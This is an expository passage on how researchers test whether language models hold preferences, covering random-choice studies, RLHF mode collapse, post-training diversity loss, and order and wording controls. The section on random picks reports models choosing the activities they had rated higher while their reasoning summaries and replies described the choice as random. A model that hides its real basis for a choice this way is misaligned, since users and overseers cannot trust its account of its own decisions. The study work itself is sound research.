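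Identical copies of an option reveal only habits tied to position or labels. To detect a habit of picking shorter names, for example, the investigator needs options that are equivalent but not identical, such as the same conversion task under a short name and a long one.

A switch can also mislead. If the benefit is that "the user would find this one slightly more useful", a model trained to be helpful may treat the sentence as an instruction and follow it even if it prefers the other option. Using a donation as the benefit gives less of a hint about what the user wants, though probably still some.

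### Random picks that follow a model's ratings

Betley and colleagues tested whether models pick arbitrarily when asked for a random choice, a request that seems to remove every reason to favour one option. They listed 100 leisure activities for a group of friends in Los Angeles, from a hike in a state park to a hunting trip, and had each model rate every activity from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer). They averaged 20 ratings per activity, collected with five different wordings. In separate conversations, the friends said they were split between two activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random, without factoring in any preferences. The study used 10,000 randomly drawn pairs.

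The models picked activities in three settings: without tools, with a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and with a fair coin flip. Either tool makes it easy to pick at random. For example, a model could decide in advance to pick the first activity if the clock's last digit is even. The table shows the correlation between an activity's average rating and how often the model picked it, for three models, each at its highest or second-highest available reasoning setting.

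| Model | No tools | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Without tools, all three tended to pick activities they had rated highly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did too, with a correlation of 0.61 (0.59 with the clock). With the coin, the remaining correlations in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

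GPT-5.5 checked the time in every response, but the clock helped it much less because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes did the same. It had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one conversation, it took an even number to mean the first option, which was Mount Baldy. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, but it used a different rule and picked Mount Baldy again. A coin leaves less room for this because heads conventionally means the first option. More reasoning also reduced the bias, and at maximum effort neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 showed any.

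These correlations measure how closely the picks follow the ratings. They don't measure how lopsided the picks are, so a correlation of 0.82 could arise from selection rates that range from 40% to 60% or from 10% to 90%.

Betley and colleagues also estimated how many picks were biased. If a model picks its higher-rated activity 70% of the time, at least 40% of its picks must be biased, because the other 60% split evenly and contribute only 30 percentage points. They then had another model classify the reasoning summaries that the companies provide. The summaries rarely mentioned that the model was choosing the activity it preferred. Most described the pick as random, or included a caveat that a language model can't be perfectly random but would try. The replies to the friends disclosed the preference even less often.

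It is less clear what kind of valuation the picks reflect. A model might rate a risky activity low, and avoid picking it, because the activity could hurt the friends. To check this, Betley and colleagues had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. For GPT-5.5 without tools, the welfare ratings predicted the picks almost as well as the preference ratings did (0.80 against 0.82), and for Claude Opus 4.8 they did slightly better (0.54 against 0.46). In most other cases with biased picks, the welfare ratings added little predictive power beyond the preference ratings. For example, a slaughterhouse tour had an average welfare rating but a low preference rating, and models seldom picked it. But the two sets of ratings are too similar for the study to rule out the welfare explanation.

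Under either explanation, the picks were not arbitrary, because ratings from separate conversations predicted them. A tendency to pick the number 17 lacks this kind of evidence unless 17 also scores higher than other numbers on a separate measure of what the model values.

### Names, numbers and invented cities

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices where it is harder to say what would count as a reason. The title refers to a finding in psychology that people tend to match the invented word "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. The study classed letters as closer to one sound or the other.

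Five models chose between two numbers below 1,000 and between two common American first names. Four of them also chose between two city names that a language model had invented. There were 200 pairs of each kind. A model compared each pair in both orders under each of 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per kind.

| Feature | Comparisons won by the option with more of the feature, lowest to highest model |
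|---|---|
| Larger number | 70–79% |
| Prime number | 60–73% |
| First name starting with a vowel | 60–76% |
| First name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| First name more common among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |
| First name with more "bouba" letters | 53–62% |
| City name with more "bouba" letters | 57–61% |
| Longer city name | 39–43% |

With only 200 pairs, some features will have high win rates by chance. Blumer and colleagues therefore ranked the items at random three times, used each ranking to choose a winner in every pair, and recalculated the win rates. The larger number won 41%, 48% and 55% of the time, well below the rates in the models' answers.

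Some of these leanings could reasonably be called preferences. Size, sound and popularity are features of the options themselves, unlike position in the prompt. The win rates are averaged over both orders and 50 wordings, so no single order or wording produced them. They also changed little at lower temperatures for the three models tested that way. The leanings carried over to new comparisons too. Blumer and colleagues built pairs that differed in one feature and as little else as possible, and a statistical model based on the original choices predicted the new win rates well (correlations of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names). Meaning also seemed to matter. Under nearly every wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured cities named after myths or ancient cities and disfavoured those named after medieval trades or chess.

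But a tie-breaking rule could produce much of the same evidence. If a model took the larger number only because it had to take one, all its choices would still fit a single ranking, so such consistency proves little. When the model was asked which number it would "put first", its answers followed the number line, and only 0.2% of the comparisons went against their best-fitting ranking. The wording that sounds most like a question about preference, which number it would "personally fancy", gave some of the least consistent answers, with a third of the comparisons going against their best-fitting ranking.

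The models also had to reply with one of the two options and nothing else, so they could not express indifference. Some leanings depended on what else varied between the options. The models chose multiples of 10 in only 37% to 52% of the original comparisons, but in well over half of those in which the other features were nearly equal.

Agreement between the models is weak evidence for or against a preference. They learn from much the same text, which may present recent names more favorably. But people also pick up their taste in names from those around them, and we still consider it their taste.

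Offering a small benefit for choosing the other option would be more informative. Suppose a model picks Olivia over Linda 75 times in 100 (an invented figure), but only five times in 100 when picking Linda triggers a ten-cent donation. The name's popularity was then probably only breaking a tie. If it takes a $50 donation to change the model's choice, and the model also favors Olivia when it has to name a character in a story, the case for a preference is much stronger. Blumer and colleagues varied the features and the wording but did not offer benefits of this kind.

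For now, first names seem better candidates for a preference than numbers. The models' reasoning about names often referred to their sound, cultural associations and modernity, reasons a parent might give, although the activity study is a reason not to take such reasoning at face value. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for preferring 742 to 316.

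## How post-training narrows a model's answers

Post-training can turn an answer that is slightly more likely than the alternatives into one the model gives almost every time. In Ansari's study, for example, tuned versions of small models concentrated on a few numbers that nothing in the request favoured. An investigator who has counted 90 metaphors in 100 answers therefore needs to know how much of that imbalance post-training could have produced, and how small the original difference could have been. There is an exact formula for this effect in an idealised form of RLHF.

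### The optimum under a KL penalty

The starting model in RLHF is usually the model after SFT. Let π₀(y) be its probability of answer y, R(y) the reward for that answer, and π(y) the answer's probability after training. With β as the KL weight, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and starting models, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible distribution is

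π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula for π* shows that R(y) equals β ln[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the first equation leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term is the same for every π. The remaining sum is also a KL divergence, but from π*, so J is highest only when π equals π*.

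Z cancels out when two answers are compared, so the trained log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. The table applies this formula to the two tasks. The gap is positive when the metaphors receive the higher reward.

| Starting split (metaphors–conversions) | Reward gap | β | Trained split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80–20 |
| 60–40 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 92–8 |
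| 60–40 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 99.6–0.4 |
| 90–10 | 0 | any | 90–10 |
| 50–50 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 90–10 |
| 50–50 | 0.0022 | 0.001 | 90–10 |
| 99–1 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 90–10 |

A reward gap of 0.1 can reflect a very slight difference in raters' preferences. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry scale, on which the gap equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. On that scale, a gap of 0.1 means that raters favour the metaphors in 52.5% of comparisons. If developers train on these rewards without rescaling them, a β of 0.05 is enough to move the model from 60% metaphors to 92%.

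The same 90–10 split can also have different origins. The starting model may already have had that split, with no difference in reward. Or it may have been evenly split, with a reward gap of 2.2β, which could be 0.11 or 0.0022 depending on β. Training may even have rewarded the conversions more, if the starting model named the metaphors 99% of the time. So the sharpness of a distribution doesn't show how strongly training rewarded an answer. To calculate the reward gap, an investigator would also need to know β and the starting probabilities, and the calculation would hold only if training had reached the optimum.

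β can also affect which answer the trained model favours. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but the lower-reward answer was nearly seven times as likely before training. The formula predicts that the trained model will give the two answers equal probability when β is about 0.13. As predicted, the model favoured the lower-reward answer at a β of 0.15 and the higher-reward answer at 0.10.

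GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the KL-regularized objective itself produces mode collapse, even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect training. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers that started out equally likely more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When two good answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at any β, so an answer that started out rare relative to the other remains so.

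*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Because exp(R/β) is never zero, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. The mathematics is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will in practice never appear in a sample, so this guarantee does little to keep sampled answers varied when β is small.

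If the objective causes the collapse, changing the objective should reduce it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by giving rarer answers above a quality threshold just enough extra reward to cancel the starting model's bias toward more common ones. A model that fully optimized this new objective would be equally likely to give any answer above the threshold. The change increased both diversity and quality in their experiments with language models and molecule-design models.

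### Where training departs from the optimum

Real training may never reach this optimum. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the KL penalty entirely. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers also rarely train a model until it stops changing. They expect a model in these circumstances to stay fairly close to its starting point, so they consider the formula a reasonable approximation. However, if the developers didn't use a KL penalty, there is no β to put into the formula.

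A model may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as in training on mathematics problems. As β shrinks, the ideal distribution approaches that of the starting model with the wrong answers removed and the proportions among the right ones unchanged. A real model can often only approximate this. In Dymetman's example, three of five possible answers are correct. One approximation keeps the ideal proportions among those three but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. When β is below about 0.06, the second scores higher because accuracy then counts for more than closeness to the starting model.

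The path that training takes can cause narrowing as well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that maximises the average reward, known as the expected return. In their simplified model, the log-odds of answer i against answer j change at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. Each answer's probability multiplies its own update, so the more common of two equally good answers pulls ahead.

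Suppose a model names the metaphors 60% of the time and the conversions 30% of the time, and refuses in the remaining 10%. Naming either task earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so naming either task earns 0.1 more than average. The log-odds of metaphors against conversions then grow at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, even though both tasks earn the same reward. By the time refusals have fallen to 1%, the metaphors' share of the answers that name a task has grown from 67% to about 80%. The drift slows as refusals disappear, because the reward for both tasks gets closer to the average, and it would not have started if refusals had earned the same reward.

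Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, which seems too strong for a training run of limited length. With a KL penalty, the optimum would also restore the original two-to-one ratio between the tasks. But a run with a weak penalty, or one that stops early, could keep much of the drift. To remove the drift, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the answer's probability. In a grid task with four equally rewarded regions, the common training algorithm GRPO concentrated on one region despite a bonus for exploration, while the modified version covered all four.

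Other training methods have a different optimum. In the form of self-distillation that Nicolicioiu and colleagues study, the model learns to imitate the answers it would give if it were shown a correct sample answer. This favours correct answers that resemble the samples, most of which are of a kind the model already produces often. In a simulation with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed onto the one the starting model slightly favoured, whatever the KL weight. GRPO kept both regions as long as there was some KL penalty.

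### Raters who prefer typical text

The rewards can themselves favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of the people who compare answers to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

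R(y) = U(y) + α ln π₀(y)

where U(y) is the answer's real quality, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term.) Putting this reward into the KL formula gives

trained log-odds = (1 + α/β) × starting log-odds + quality gap / β

If two answers are equally good, the bias multiplies the starting log-odds. When α equals β, the multiplier is 2 and a 60–40 split becomes 69–31. When α is four times β, the multiplier is 5 and the split becomes 88–12. That is close to the 90–10 result, even though no rater valued metaphors above conversions.

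*Verbalized Sampling* measures the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more probable one more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but less clear evidence of bias, because typical answers may also be clearer or better organised. The estimates use log-probability per token, so dividing them by the β of a training run that scores whole answers would not give the right multiplier.

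Typicality bias can't be the only cause of narrowing. It widens the gaps in probability between equally good answers but keeps the starting model's ranking of them, whereas tuning often changed which number a model favoured most when asked for a random one.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model may still be able to give answers that almost never appear in reply to a direct question if the question changes. Zhang and colleagues requested a joke about coffee five times and got the same joke each time. Their method, verbalized sampling, instead asks the model for five responses and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

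Most of the improvement seems to come from asking for a list. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 for direct requests, 58.8 for a plain list and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found verbalized sampling about as good as asking for all possible answers, or somewhat worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 87% with probabilities and 93% without. For a small Llama model, coverage was 94% with probabilities and 92% without.

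Suppose a model is asked directly 100 times and names the metaphors every time, but when asked for several tasks and their probabilities, it lists the conversions at 30%. The list shows the model can still produce the other answer. But the 30% is part of the generated text and doesn't measure how often the model would name the conversions if asked directly.

### The stage at which answers narrow

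Early discussion of mode collapse in language models attributed it to RLHF. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus described the behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked whether bugs are real, the model gave nearly the same reply each time, saying there was no single answer. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older model davinci chose almost uniformly. If janus rewrote part of a reply, the model often still ended with the same sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the output soon became nonsense.

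In the post's original title, janus attributed all this to RLHF, but later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had given the highest score. Davinci was also the wrong comparison, because OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a different base model.

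In 2023, other researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the work, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. This model did not concentrate on 97, and the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models. The researchers saw no strong reason to think RLHF causes more mode collapse than other fine-tuning, and argued that its KL penalty might even limit the loss of entropy. One critic objected that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than those of text-davinci-002, and that next-token entropy could miss this. For example, a model might have many ways to continue each sentence and still end every story with a wedding.

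OpenAI had published too little about its training for outsiders to separate the effects of each stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated them using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from every stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

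| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning from the base model) | not used | not used | only stage | 94% (median) |

A plausible explanation for the difference between Think and Instruct is their SFT data. The developers trained Think on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. However, they started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint. The 38% loss is therefore what remained after Instruct's SFT had restored some of the diversity, so it doesn't show how the Instruct data would affect a base model. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more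 varied sources.

The RL-Zero result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers much. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the final training stage in Olmo 3 used rewards that a program could check, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct, and had no KL penalty. Even this kind of reinforcement learning narrowed some answers considerably. On a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

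Some of the narrowing was an improvement, since a model that gives fewer wrong answers also gives fewer different ones. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers only. By that measure, 83% of the loss in diversity remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a language model judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

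In the Think line's stories, measured variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while measured variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An investigator who measured only the wording would conclude that post-training had made the stories more diverse.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. This reduced accuracy on hard tasks but did not restore diversity. They conclude that changing how a model is used can't by itself fix the collapse, but that goes further than their experiment, because they did not try verbalized sampling, which recovered much of the lost diversity in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

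### Models that are too diverse

Post-trained models can also vary their answers too much. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For fixed options, it is the sum of the squared probabilities. If people split 60–40 and a model imitating them splits 90–10, their collision probabilities are 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Dividing the model's by the people's gives a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means they are too diverse.

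Skobelev and colleagues had four small instruction-tuned models answer survey questions as members of various demographic groups. Three models' answers were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth's were close to the human level. On programming problems, where they measured how similar the programs were in structure, the two Gemma models' answers were too narrow and the two Qwen models' were too diverse, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

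Fine-tuning on a small number of real human answers narrowed one model's survey answers, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level. Whether supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's answers therefore depends on the data and how much of it is used.

This standard works for a model that is supposed to imitate a population. But when an investigator asks which task the model itself would rather do, there is no human distribution its answers should match, so the investigator has to compare the model with its earlier versions.

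### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

If the base model and the intermediate versions are available, the investigator can ask each of them about the metaphors and the temperatures, in both orders. Suppose the share of answers that choose the metaphors is 55% in the base model, 80% after SFT, 88% after DPO and 90% after reinforcement learning. The log-odds rise by 2.0 in total, and SFT accounts for 1.2 of that. SFT has no reward and no β, so the KL formula can't explain most of the change.

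One question can't show whether training sharpened the model's answers in general or changed its answers about these tasks in particular. To find out, the investigator should ask about many unrelated pairs and plot the trained log-odds against the base log-odds. If training only sharpened existing leanings, the points should lie close to a straight line through zero, whose slope measures the sharpening. With a slope of 3, for example, a 55–45 lean would become about 65–35. The remaining shift to 90–10, about 1.6 in log-odds, would be specific to metaphors and temperatures.

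That remainder is the better candidate for a preference, though it might come from an SFT dataset that happened to contain many metaphors. It could still be a preference in that case, because the definition depends on how stable the disposition is and what it responds to, not on how the model acquired it. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most commercial models because they have no access to the base version.

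## Changing the order, labels and wording of the question

A lean that remains after the comparison with earlier versions could still result from how the question is framed. The next check is to change the order, labels and wording, which should not affect a preference, and see whether the answers change.

### Which changes should make no difference

If a model prefers writing metaphors to converting temperatures, it should choose the same task when the prompt changes the order of the tasks, their labels (A and B, 1 and 2, or two random letters), the line breaks or the capitalization. It should also do so when the prompt uses a synonym, such as "would you sooner do" for "would you rather do", because none of these changes affects what the model would have to do. New information may reasonably change its choice. For example, the model may switch to the conversions if it learns that the user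 needs the temperatures within the hour. It may also switch if the prompt says it will get the conversions unless it asks for something else, because this changes the default and hints at what the user expects.

The line between these two kinds of change is open to dispute. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first. Both versions describe the same numbers of survivors and deaths,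 so the result looks like a plain inconsistency.

But a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make the first programme better under the first description than under the second. An official who talks about survivors may also be hinting at which programme to choose. If so, the two descriptions give readers different information, and answering them differently isn't inconsistent.

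Political vocabulary raises the same problem for language models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put matched questions on ten contested topics to ten models. One question in a pair might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are not strictly equivalent, because a contested label can carry assumptions of its own. Such a reversal is therefore weaker evidence of a framing artifact than one caused by swapping A and B. It is safer to decide which changes count as irrelevant before looking at the answers, because afterwards it is tempting to find a reason why an inconvenient change mattered.

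### Separating position from content

Suppose an option wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 15% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which suggests a very slight preference. Log-odds give a different estimate. If the effects of content (c) and position (p) add up, the log-odds are c + p when the option comes first and c − p when it comes second. Here the two values are 2.94 and −1.73, so

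c = (2.94 − 1.73) / 2 = 0.60

p = (2.94 + 1.73) / 2 = 2.34

A content effect of 0.60 would by itself produce a split of about 65 to 35. The average of the percentages is lower because the strong position effect pushes both results toward 0% or 100%, where a change in log-odds changes the percentage very little.

The 65% estimate is uncertain. With 100 answers in each order, the 95% interval for the content effect runs from about 0.08 to 1.13, or from 52% to 76%. The estimate also assumes that the effects of content and position add up. Suppose the model ignores the content in 80% of conversations and names whichever option comes first. In the other 20%, it ignores the position and chooses this option 75% of the time. It would still choose the option 95% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, but the rate for its content-based choices would be 75% rather than 65%.

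Results for other pairs can help decide between these two accounts. If the effects add together, an option that the model strongly prefers should win nearly every time, even when it comes second. If the model ignores content 80% of the time, no option can win more than 20% of the time when it comes second.

### When an average looks like indifference

Averaging over both orders can also make a model look neutral when it gives the same answer whatever the sentences say. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested 12 models for social bias. One test used 1,508 pairs of sentences about social groups and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. Qwen3.5-9B identified the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 1.000 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is 0.50 because the model answered yes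 to almost every question. By contrast, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.826 and 0.807, so its average of 0.816 describes it well in either order.

The average also doesn't show that Qwen3.5-9B had no lean. Suppose a model has a content effect of 1.0, enough on its own for a 73–27 split, and a position effect of 6. It would choose the same option 99.9% of the time in one order and 0.7% in the other, for an average of 50.3%. When position dominates this much, the average contains almost no information about content. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues turned Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning off, its probabilities changed to 0.353 and 0.939, the average rose to 0.646, and the effect of order reversed.

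Researchers should report the result for each order of the options as well as the average. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses models as judges of research ideas, counts a comparison as stable only if the same idea wins in both orders. It lists the unstable comparisons separately because averaging the two orders would hide them.

If the order of the tasks is reversed while the labels stay in the order A, B, each task gets both a new position and a new letter, so either could explain a changed answer. To separate the two, the investigator also has to exchange the letters while the tasks stay where they are. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did this for five decision models on questions about rich and poor people. For the model Clef, exchanging the letters changed the chosen answer in 7.5% of cases, and reversing the order changed it in 9.5%, so the letters probably explain most of its instability.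 For Laya the figures were 8.7% and 28.8%, which suggests that position is the main cause.

Labels can also carry meaning. When the labels were the words "poor", "rich" and "unknown" instead of letters, Laya kept its original answer in only 77.8% of cases. Random letters avoid this problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* draws two random letters for each pair of options and keeps each letter with its option in both orders. A model's bias toward the letter Q could still distort one comparison, but the effect should average out over many pairs.

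### Crossing order with wording

A single wording can be as misleading as a single order, so the full check combines them:

1. Collect several wordings of the question from people or models that work independently of one another.
2. Ask each wording in both orders, with random letters as labels and a new conversation for every answer.
3. Take enough samples of each combination to make sampling noise small.
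4. Convert the percentages to log-odds and calculate the content and position effects for each wording.
5. Compare the variation between orders, between wordings and between repeated samples.

If a combination gives 0% or 100%, its log-odds are infinite. The usual remedies are to add 0.5 to each count or to fit a logistic regression to all the answers together.

The table shows invented results for the two tasks, with 200 answers for each combination of wording and order.

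| Wording | Metaphors when first | Metaphors when second | Content effect | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you rather do? | 90% | 50% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Choose the task you would like to get. | 88% | 45% | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| You can have either of these. Which do you want? | 92% | 60% | 1.42 | 1.02 |
| Which is the better use of your time? | 70% | 20% | −0.27 | 1.12 |

The average content effect is 0.79 and the average position effect is 1.08. Position adds 1.08², or about 1.17, to the variance of the log-odds. The four content effects have a variance of 0.544, of which 0.018 is sampling noise, so wording adds about 0.53. Sampling noise within each combination adds 0.04. Position therefore accounts for 68% of the variation around the average, wording for 30% and sampling noise for 2%.

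With only one pair of tasks, content is a constant and has no variance. Across many pairs, the investigator can write

variance of log-odds = content + position + wording + sampling noise

where the content term measures how much the average effect differs from pair to pair. If that term is small next to position and wording, the answers depend more on how the investigator asks than on what the tasks are. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a fuller version of this formula, with extra terms for wordings that affect some items more than others.

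In the invented example, the 95% interval for the average content effect runs from −0.39 to 1.96, or from 40% to 88%. Asking each question 20,000 times instead of 200 would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four wordings.

The last wording is the main reason the full set doesn't support a preference, and it may not belong in the set. A model could think that conversions are a better use of time and still prefer metaphors. *Hidden Measurement Error* requires all the wordings to measure the same thing, and this one arguably measures usefulness. Without it, the interval is 0.48 to 1.80, or 62% to 86%, which would support a preference for metaphors. The conclusion therefore depends on what counts as a paraphrase, much as it does in the disease problem.

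### Why the wordings should come from several writers

Asking a language model is the quickest way to get ten paraphrases, but they may be too much alike. Post-training tends to narrow a model's output, so the paraphrases could use different words but all address the reader as "you", ask about liking and put the options at the end. Answers would then vary little between wordings, and the investigator would report a small wording effect and an overly precise estimate of the content effect, even though a question from a different writer might have changed the result.

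Agreement between nearly identical question formats can give false reassurance. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and repetitive work, in five different formats. Two nearly identical formats, one asking models to choose between outcomes and the other asking them to predict their choice, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.99. But the ranking from the models' actual choices had a correlation of −0.29 with the ranking from a format that offered points along with a drawback described in words.

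Hung also used the five models with complete results to estimate how much extra data would raise a reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if a new set of formats and repeats reproduced a model's profile perfectly. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise it from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.516. Formats differ more than paraphrases do, so adding wordings may help less than adding formats. Still, once sampling noise is low, a new wording from another person, another family of models or an established questionnaire is probably more useful than another hundred answers to an existing one.

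### What the survey studies found

Much of the early evidence on order and wording came from researchers who gave language models questionnaires written for people. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau household survey to 43 models and read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, even when A was no longer the first label.

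Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. The base models' averages were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but were still closer to uniform than to the US population. Even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

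This is strong evidence that the original answers depended more on the labels and order of the options than on their content, but weaker evidence that the models had no leanings. A model that strongly favors one letter also gives a uniform result when its answers are averaged over all orders. Many of the questions also asked for facts, such as the respondent's sex or health insurance, which don't apply to a language model.

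In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react to changes in wording as people do. They built 2,578 pairs of survey questions and collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models. Some pairs contained a change known to sway people, such as reversing the options or adding "don't know". Others added typos or scrambled letters, which don't usually change people's answers. No model matched the human pattern on all five types of bias, and every model reacted significantly to some of the misspellings. The Llama 2 models with RLHF were less sensitive than their base versions to the changes that sway people, but more sensitive to misspellings. Where misspellings significantly affected both versions, the effect was 81% larger on average in the RLHF version.

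In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effect of format with differences between countries. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from opinion surveys conducted in 15 countries. The four-point answer scale ran from "very important" to "not at all important" in some prompts and in the reverse order in others. The models had to reply with a number in some prompts and with the text of the option in others. They ran every question three times at temperature 0 and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

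All five models' answers changed significantly when only the presentation changed. The average shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. The choice of format could therefore change which country a model appeared to resemble.

National averages hide most of the variation between individuals, so the comparison doesn't show that models are less consistent than individual people. Temperature 0 may also have exaggerated the changes when two answers were almost tied.

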